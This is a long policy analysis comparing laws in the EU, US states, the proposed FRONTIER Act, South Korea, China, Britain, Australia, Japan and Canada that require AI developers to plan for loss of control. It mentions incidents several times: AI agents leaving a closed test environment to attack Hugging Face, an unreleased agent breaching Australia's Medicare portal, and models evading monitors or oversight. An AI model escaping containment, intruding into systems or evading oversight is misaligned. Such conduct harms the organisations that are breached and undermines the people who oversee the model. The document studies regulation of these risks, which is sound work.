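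The attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem. OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) exempts the test in which the attack began. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company, although OpenAI had meant them to stay in a closed environment. It would be odd for a developer to lose the exemption by deliberately testing a model on the open internet but keep it if the model got there by itself. A legislature can avoid most of this argument by applying the duty to training or internal use, as California does, whether or not the model is on the market.

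### Developers choose their own tiers

Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET considers it a safeguard that they must set the tiers beforehand, because a company cannot relax them to suit a particular release. This helps, but less than CSET suggests, because a company may update its framework. It must explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A signatory could therefore raise a threshold, as METR did in its example plan, if it had a plausible explanation.

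The Code limits this freedom by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods in many places. It defines best practice as what developers of such models accept, and the state of the art as the most advanced methods, which go beyond best practice. So a company that invents a better way to monitor agents may raise the standard for its competitors. But if the whole industry tests poorly for loss of control, the Code gives officials little to compare those tests with.

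Companies might also excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that rival models are just as dangerous. Some frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, under which a developer counts only the danger its model adds to what is already available. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office told signatories in July that they may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This restriction seems right, because without it the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone, as each company could truthfully say that its own model added very little danger.

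In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that officials see technical results but not the judgments behind them, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. This criticism applies less to signatories, who must keep track of their key decisions and justify some of their methods if the AI Office asks. But a common list of decisions would still make it easier for officials to know what to ask for and to compare companies.

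The public sees much less than officials do. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Some details should stay secret, since a precise account of a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. But CSET is right that the rule greatly reduces public scrutiny, particularly because the company first judges whether publication is necessary.

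The AI Office therefore needs enough staff to read what it receives. The chairs wanted its safety unit to have 100 staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 when enforcement began. The two figures may not describe exactly the same unit, but the gap is large. The office nevertheless sent its first formal information requests in late August, and some covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

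### The European rules on the scale of four duties

The Code places a weak duty on signatories to publish a plan, but strong duties to follow it and to include minimum content. A signatory must implement its framework and check at least once a year whether it has done so. A framework without tiers for loss of control would fall short of the Code even if the company followed it faithfully.

The Code also includes the strongest duty, to keep risk acceptable, but the company writes the test for what is acceptable. A signatory that judges the risk unacceptable must not go ahead. If it judges the risk acceptable, it has to justify that judgment and the tiers behind it, and officials can dispute the justification. Suppose the company in the example decides that its agent is safe because monitoring catches 95% of harmful attempts. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a required percentage, so an official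 who thinks 99% is necessary would have to argue that the company's choice was inappropriate.

Meta's position is less clear. The Act requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That duty concerns the risk itself and could in principle be stricter than anything in the Code. But Article 55 does not specify how far a developer must reduce the risk, or expressly require it to stop if it can't. Until the Commission decides whether Meta's alternative is adequate, or a court reviews such a decision, developers that haven't signed the Code can't be sure how much the Act requires of them.

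## What do US state laws require, and what would a federal law change?

Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to plan for loss of control, so in the United States only state laws impose this duty. California's is the only one already in force. It covers models that a company never releases, which the European rules may not. In most other respects it requires less than the EU's Code of Practice, and much less than an earlier bill that California's legislature passed.

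### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The shutdown requirement dealt directly with loss of control. The bill would also have required developers to keep risk acceptable, by barring them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

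Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and the state formed a group of experts. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which others can check developers' claims about their safeguards.

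Wiener's next bill, SB 53, built on this report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state law designed for potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that were too risky. An early draft would have let the state's attorney general revise the definitions by regulation. Under the final law, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Updating the compute threshold therefore requires another law.

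The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because SB 53 leaves room for experiment while giving the state information. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, quotes Newsom himself as saying that the law "does a little, not enough." The two groups largely agree that the law collects information and leaves decisions about risk to the developer.

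### California's planning duty

The planning duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

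The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Most correspond to steps in the risk management cycle, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, securing unreleased weights and responding to incidents. Two matter most for loss of control. The developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

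A developer can comply without promising much. For example, it has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could arguably meet that requirement by writing that it uses them when its managers see a need.

According to the National Law Review, all frontier developers, including those with little revenue, must publish a separate report when they release a new or substantially modified model. It must include details such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outsiders took part. The duty begins at release, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model that only it uses.

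Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of those models. This gives officials information about the period before release that few governments have. But the summaries contain only what the developer's assessors know. For example, OpenAI's summary could have mentioned the warning signs of May 2026 only if its writers had heard of them.

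Whistleblowers are supposed to fill such gaps. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Other California law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, so the person most exposed is an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law. The first person to notice a new kind of AI misbehaviour is likely to be in that position.

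### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its planning duty closely follows California's. The main institutional difference is that a dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, whereas California spreads the work among agencies with other duties.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages. Its most distinctive requirement is a yearly independent audit of compliance, which starts in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires such an audit.

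*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the three laws as sharing transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can therefore probably write one framework for all three states, though it will need extra procedures for Illinois's audits.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53's clearest success so far is its spread to New York and Illinois. The law has also produced documents that outsiders can examine, such as OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026. It is much harder to show that the law has made any developer safer. It did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face and may not have required OpenAI to report it.

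Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53, which has applied since January, a critical first step, but they list much work still to do. They discuss which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They also conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Their other two conclusions bear directly on loss of control: California must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it must prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

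Their judgement is well informed but not detached. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the authors, co-led the expert group whose approach the law adopted and has since moved to Anthropic. Another author now works at the office that receives developers' reports. Still, when people this close to the law list such basic gaps, the gaps are probably real.

The main difficulty, which ARI identified before the law took effect, is that a developer is bound by its own commitments but the state has no systematic way to verify that it keeps them. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If no violations come to light in a year, the developer may have followed its framework, or nobody may have checked.

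California's government evidently wants more. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Days later he ordered officials to implement them faster and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. His order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and advancing a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

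### The federal bill's planning duty

The FRONTIER Act bill (H.R. 9925), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, takes much of its planning duty from SB 53. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
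- A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must write, publish and follow a framework. It must also commission a yearly audit of whether it complied.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

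The federal bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover some companies that California's SB 53 does not. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion on development would need a framework under the bill but not under SB 53. Conversely, a company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years needs a framework under SB 53 but would not need one under the bill. Neither would require a framework from a laboratory that has spent billions and sells nothing, even if it runs a very capable agent on its own servers.

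The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is a serious limitation if small models keep getting more capable, because the department could not extend the duty to a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the plan | Ten subjects in the law | Nine subjects in the bill, plus minimum requirements that a Commerce official sets |
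| Internal use | Review before extensive internal use; managing the risk, including evasion of oversight | Review of whether to use the model internally at all |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the official accepts |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for certain employees | No |

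The bill is stricter than SB 53 in one way, because the developer must describe how it decides whether to use any frontier model internally, however limited the use. But the bill's list of subjects omits how the developer manages the risk afterwards and what it does about a model that gets around oversight, which are the parts of SB 53 most relevant to loss of control. For the larger developers, outside assessments would partly make up for these omissions, because the assessors must also examine internal use.

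### What minimum content adds

The most important addition is the power of a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue the first rules and would review them every year.

Suppose a framework says that, before using a new model widely inside the company, the developer will consider whether further safeguards are appropriate. This commitment probably satisfies SB 53, since the framework addresses the subject, but it is nearly impossible to break because a single meeting would fulfill it. The Under Secretary could require every framework to specify the tests that come before internal use, the result that would stop the project, and who may order a shutdown. A framework with only the vague commitment would then be unlawful as soon as the developer published it, even if nothing had gone wrong.

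Requiring minimum content in every framework would also make it harder for developers to drop safety commitments, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. If federal rules required each framework to set conditions for a pause, a developer could still argue over the conditions but could not delete them. Its American competitors would face the same requirement, so a cautious developer would lose less by being specific.

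How much the bill would change depends on who writes the rules. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so an administration that dislikes regulation could issue requirements that do little more than repeat the bill's nine subjects. Even a determined official would have to invite public comment first and might then have to defend the rules in court.

The July text also has two drafting problems. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but the bill's clause on frameworks lists its nine subjects without mentioning those requirements. A developer could argue that a framework covering the nine subjects is lawful even if it doesn't meet the requirements. The list also leaves out how the developer applies safeguards when it finds a risk, although it refers to "such mitigation"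 as if an earlier item had covered it. The sponsors could fix both problems in a few lines.

### How much state law would survive

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call this preemption, and it is the most disputed part of the bill.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The narrower July text would override state duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, their protections for minors and control of their own purchases. But the July preemption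 has no expiry date, so states would lose authority over those three areas indefinitely.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The clause protects every AI developer, including those too small to need a federal plan. The company with $800 million in spending would therefore be free of California's planning duty and have no federal one. If the president signed the July text on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcing their duties that day, but developers would not need a federal framework until 1 March 2028.

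A state could contest this. The clause bars only "new substantive obligations", and California might argue that its obligations already existed. Its whistleblower protection would probably survive because it governs how companies treat employees, not developer disclosure, audits or incident reports. On a literal reading, states could even pass stronger laws than they have now, since a rule like SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models fits none of those three areas. The July text would thus remove the duty to publish a plan but still let states require developers to keep risk acceptable. The sponsors presumably did not intend that, and a court might find that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme in other ways.

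On 19 November Trahan published an outline with a different approach, "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws but let more protective ones stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This would close the gaps for small developers and for the first year, provided the final text counts a state duty as more protective wherever no federal duty applies.

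Judges would have difficulty deciding which law is stronger, because each is stronger in some parts. Unlike SB 53, the federal bill requires developers to report a loss of control that injured nobody, but it does not require plans to cover evasion of oversight, as SB 53 does. If judges compared whole laws, they would have to decide which of these requirements matters more. If they compared single provisions, a developer would follow the federal rule on incidents and California's rule on plans. Comparing provisions protects the public better and is probably easier to apply, but it leaves companies with the mixture of rules that they want Congress to remove.

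### Industry, states and safety groups

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says the aim is a harmonised national approach and that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. This complaint is reasonable for AI law in general. It is much weaker against planning duties for frontier developers, because those duties exempt small businesses and his examples of conflict came from online age checks. The three state laws are so far similar enough that one plan can largely serve for all of them, though his complaint will become stronger if they diverge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that states and countries already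 disagree about key definitions and scope.

Two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). A federal law that set only a floor would be a poor exchange for the industry, because companies would accept federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law.

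State politicians of both parties resist broad preemption. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill would have required safety plans from large frontier developers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in December. But Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep subjects such as child safety and fraud, which is close to the division in the July text. He still plans to reintroduce his bill because Congress has not acted.

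Public Knowledge objected to the preemption in the June draft but backed the bill after its sponsors narrowed that provision in July, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. ARI titled its assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal law that did so would make the dispute over preemption much less important, because states would have little left to add.

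### The White House and the voluntary accord

President Trump's administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In February 2026, his staff wrote to Utah's Senate leader that they were "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which then failed in that chamber. Such pressure can work, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force.

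The administration's March proposal to Congress would preempt state laws that impose undue burdens and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, notes that the proposal explicitly opposes a new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI broadly. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could answer that their Under Secretary would be part of an existing department and deal only with catastrophic risk, though that might not persuade the White House.

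On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These promises go beyond SB 53, which requires no auditor, but they are voluntary and no court can enforce them, so the accord is weaker than even a bare legal duty to publish a plan. It may still have some effect, because companies that depend on the president's goodwill have a reason not to break a promise to him in public, as long as he cares about it. The signing came just as Newsom was finishing work on a new round of state AI laws. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* treats this contrast as the central tension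 in American AI policy.

### Prospects in the new Congress

H.R. 9925 had six sponsors, three from each party, and was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan will have to introduce her revised version as a new bill.

Trahan's position is stronger now that Democrats have won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau, Frame and colleagues also report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, which would address one of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found in California.

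House Democrats can pass a bill alone. In the Senate, ending debate normally takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so even united Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

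The president's main reason to sign a federal AI law is to remove state laws, and floor preemption would remove only the weaker ones. Trahan's change therefore makes the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to get signed. Returning to the July wording would please the White House and Obernolte but anger the states, where Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have just taken full control of six more governments. Another serious incident could quickly change the politics. Without one, a federal planning duty in 2027 looks possible but unlikely, and the next real change for developers will come when New York's law takes effect on 1 January.

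## What do China, South Korea, Britain and other countries require?

South Korea already requires developers to plan for loss of control, and Australia has announced that it will. China, Britain, Japan and Canada have no such requirement, although Chinese officials and Britain's prime minister have openly described the danger.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after California's SB 53. Officials called its safety duty for the most advanced systems a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is true only if one leaves out the EU, whose duties had applied to new models since August 2025. The EU also has a compute threshold, set at a tenth of Korea's, although the newspaper contrasts Korea's technical threshold with a European focus on how people use AI.

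Most of the Act deals with other subjects, such as support for the industry, labels on deepfakes and the use of AI in critical sectors. The planning duty is in Article 32. As 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a developer must find, assess and reduce risks while it builds and runs a system. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. Under the government's decree, a system must meet three conditions before any of this applies:

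- Its training took at least 10^26 operations in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

In January the government believed that no model, Korean or foreign, met all three conditions. The compute threshold is very unlikely to be the reason, because SB 53 uses almost the same figure and OpenAI has published a framework to comply with that law. Korean officials had either underestimated how much computing power some developers use or, more likely, read the other two conditions narrowly. The condition about effects is also somewhat circular, because a developer has to judge how dangerous its system is before it can know whether the law requires it to assess the danger.

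Article 32 covers risks and accidents in general and does not mention loss of control. A system that nobody can shut down would presumably threaten people's safety, so a careful developer would include that risk. But a developer that never tested whether its model could evade a monitor could argue that the article didn't require such a test.

Of the four duties, Korea leaves out publication. Developers must submit their results to a minister but don't have to make them public. The Act sets minimum content only in outline. It requires developers to reduce risk but doesn't state how far, so it does not clearly oblige them to keep risk at an acceptable level.

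The South Korean government promised not to investigate or penalize developers during a grace period of at least a year, which it said it might extend. The grace period will end in January 2027 at the earliest. After that, officials can fine a developer only if it ignores an order to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), less than OpenAI says it spends every hour searching its old records for incidents.

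The Act requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in Korea, so officials at least have someone to send an order to. This requirement applies to OpenAI and Google, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

Critics say Korea moved too early. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, cites a survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups had no system for complying with the Act. The head of the group behind the survey asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" The complaint is fair for the rules on labels and critical sectors, where small companies face vague terms and possible delays. It is a weak objection to Article 32, because the compute threshold exempts nearly all of these companies.

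### China

Chinese official documents discuss loss of control more directly than Korea's Act does. The most direct is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not law and creates no duties or penalties. China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards published version 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. This version includes preventing loss of control among its principles and recommends that people keep the final say over what AI systems do. The first version, from 2024, had already described a future in which AI systems acquire outside resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control.

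China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding and contains its first article on AI. Under the article, the state will support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article does not itself require developers to plan for anything, though regulators could cite it when they write stricter rules.

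In China, the duties that affect developers in practice come from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. This lets officials delay a launch until they are satisfied, a power that neither the EU nor California has. They mostly use it to control what chatbots write. The national standard that developers follow for the assessment mainly covers forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

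The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The exemption makes sense in a law about public content, but it means that the rules do not require a Chinese developer to submit an assessment to the regulator for AI it deploys only internally.

A comprehensive AI law could close this gap. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. The government has preferred narrower rules for particular services and has made some technical standards compulsory. One of these requires labels on AI-generated content, but labels don't help keep an agent under supervision.

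Chinese developers' voluntary plans are uneven. The most thorough is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It covers loss of control and separates "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, from "red lines" that a developer must not cross. The big companies have promised less. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that covered measures such as safety teams and red-teaming but did not require them to set a threshold for loss of control. None of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 came from China. Chinese companies may still test for these dangers internally, but outsiders have much less to check their conduct against than they do for OpenAI or Anthropic.

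### Britain

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. This definition of control is close to the EU Code's, and legislators could use it to draft a law. Burnham wants other countries to agree to it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but no British law requires developers to act on it. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them help from the AI Security Institute (AISI).

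The British government had once planned to legislate. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords complaining that ministers had promised AI regulation for that session of Parliament and had still not produced it. In May, Kanishka Narayan, the minister now responsible for AI, said the government was instead building up AISI, encouraging a private industry of AI auditors, and regulating AI "at the point of use", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Regulating at the point of use means that a hospital's regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a bank's regulator with AI in banks, so no regulator is responsible for supervising a model that its developer is still training or uses only for its own research.

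Pressure for a law grew after the summer's incidents. On 4 September, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan to explain the government's response to the escape of OpenAI's agents. Ten days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers have not taken up the proposal. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan made new pledges that month, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they put no obligation on developers (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026).

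Britain's closest thing to a legal duty is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from hackers. The August list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records an amendment that Baroness Kidron tabled to find out whether the bill covered chatbots, because its original wording left this unclear. Alex Sobel, a backbench MP, had earlier proposed "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models for emergencies that an AI system causes, whether or not it is acting autonomously. On 19 October the government tabled its own clause, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring.

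Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, if an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. Officials could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers, and the objection seems right.

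Even on this reading, the clause does not require a risk management plan. It would cover loss of control when an agent breaks into someone's computers, as in July, but probably not when a model quietly sabotages its developer's safety research. Developers also don't yet know what they would have to do, because the government still has to consult the industry and write the detailed rules. The Budget gave AISI another £120 million to develop standards, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Parliament could later make those standards the minimum content of a compulsory plan, but until then they are voluntary.

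### Australia

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws instead, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no legal powers.

Australia began moving toward AI regulation before OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. In July 2026, two months before the government learned of the breach, the prime minister and two colleagues promised national standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, took this and related steps to mean that the government now thought AI needed its own regulation. That same month an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, listed misaligned AI and autonomous systems with less human oversight among the risks of frontier models, according to the law firm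 Maddocks. The breach probably made the plans stricter, sped them up and made them much easier to explain to voters.

On 10 November the Australian government announced what the law should contain. Every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia would have to publish and maintain a safety and security framework, identify and manage serious risks, and keep security controls in place throughout development and use. It would also have to let independent experts evaluate its models, report incidents rapidly and adapt when the standards change. A new regulator would enforce these requirements. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says much is undecided, including who counts as a frontier company, what a "serious risk" is, and when the duties start. Ministers had earlier aimed to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in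 early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that they were still writing the bill on the day of the announcement.

The announced duties do not mention loss of control, but a government review of the Medicare breach recommended considering mandatory reporting of a related problem, "misaligned behaviour", as well as cyber incidents. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has accepted all the review's recommendations. If Parliament uses that term, developers might have to report an agent that ignored its instructions even when nobody was hurt, which SB 53 generally doesn't require. Parliament would then need to exclude trivial cases, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the United States fails to do.

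The proposed duty also applies to companies that do business in Australia, whereas the EU's depends on placing a model on the market. This difference matters when a developer uses a model only internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an unreleased model, so OpenAI could have argued that it had never offered the model to anyone in Australia, but it would have been harder to argue that it does no business there. The proposed duty is weaker against developers with no Australian business, whose agents can still reach Australian websites.

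The review suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes. A company would commit it if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would go further than requiring a plan, because a developer could follow its own plan perfectly and still be guilty if the plan was poor. The offence would work much like a duty to keep risk acceptable. But the government has accepted only a recommendation to consider such reforms.

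An Australian parliamentary committee has since filled in some details. It wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside the laboratories, and suggests that developers who train their models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that the committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law.

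### Japan and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, is formally binding but requires very little. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures on AI, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice. The Act does not provide for fines, mention loss of control or require a plan. Japanese companies often follow official guidance voluntarily, so this approach may work better in Japan than elsewhere. It is less suited to foreign developers that have never dealt with the ministry giving the advice.

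Canada came close to imposing a general duty through its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The government later offered amendments to cover general-purpose models. The bill was mostly about harm to individuals and biased decisions, so it would have covered loss of control only indirectly. It lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. A voluntary code from 2023 remains, which asks signatories to manage risks and keep people in charge of their systems.

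### How the six countries compare

The last column places each country on the scale of four duties: publishing a plan, following it, including minimum content and keeping risk acceptable.

| Country | Binding law | Is loss of control named? | Who must plan | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with no penalties before January 2027 | No, only risks in general | Developers of systems that meet three conditions; none did in January 2026 | Minimum content in outline, with no duty to publish |
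| China | 2023 measures on generative AI; amended Cybersecurity Law | Only in the non-binding framework | Nobody, though public services need an assessment | None for loss of control |
| Britain | None for frontier developers | Only in the prime minister's statements | Nobody | None |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | No | Nobody | None; businesses must cooperate |
| Australia | None yet | Not yet, though the review names misaligned behaviour | Frontier companies operating in Australia, if a bill passes | Proposed: publish a plan and manage serious risks |
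| Canada | None for frontier developers | No | Nobody | None |

### Why they differ

At the national level, the countries where frontier developers work have generally not been the first to regulate them, even though officials there can visit the offices and question the staff. American and Chinese companies lead the field, but neither country has a national law requiring developers to plan for loss of control. Each government worries that strict rules would slow its own companies and let the other's catch up. South Korea has its own developers and did pass a law, but officials described it as primarily a way to help the industry grow, and when it took effect they thought no company would have to follow its strictest part.

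Australia has no frontier developer, so the cost of its law would fall almost entirely on foreign companies. That makes the law politically easy to pass, but those companies could respond by staying out of Australia or releasing their models there late. Australians briefly lost access to the most advanced American models in June 2026, when the United States restricted them to its own nationals, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry. Australia does have some bargaining power. It has land and renewable energy for data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large one near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

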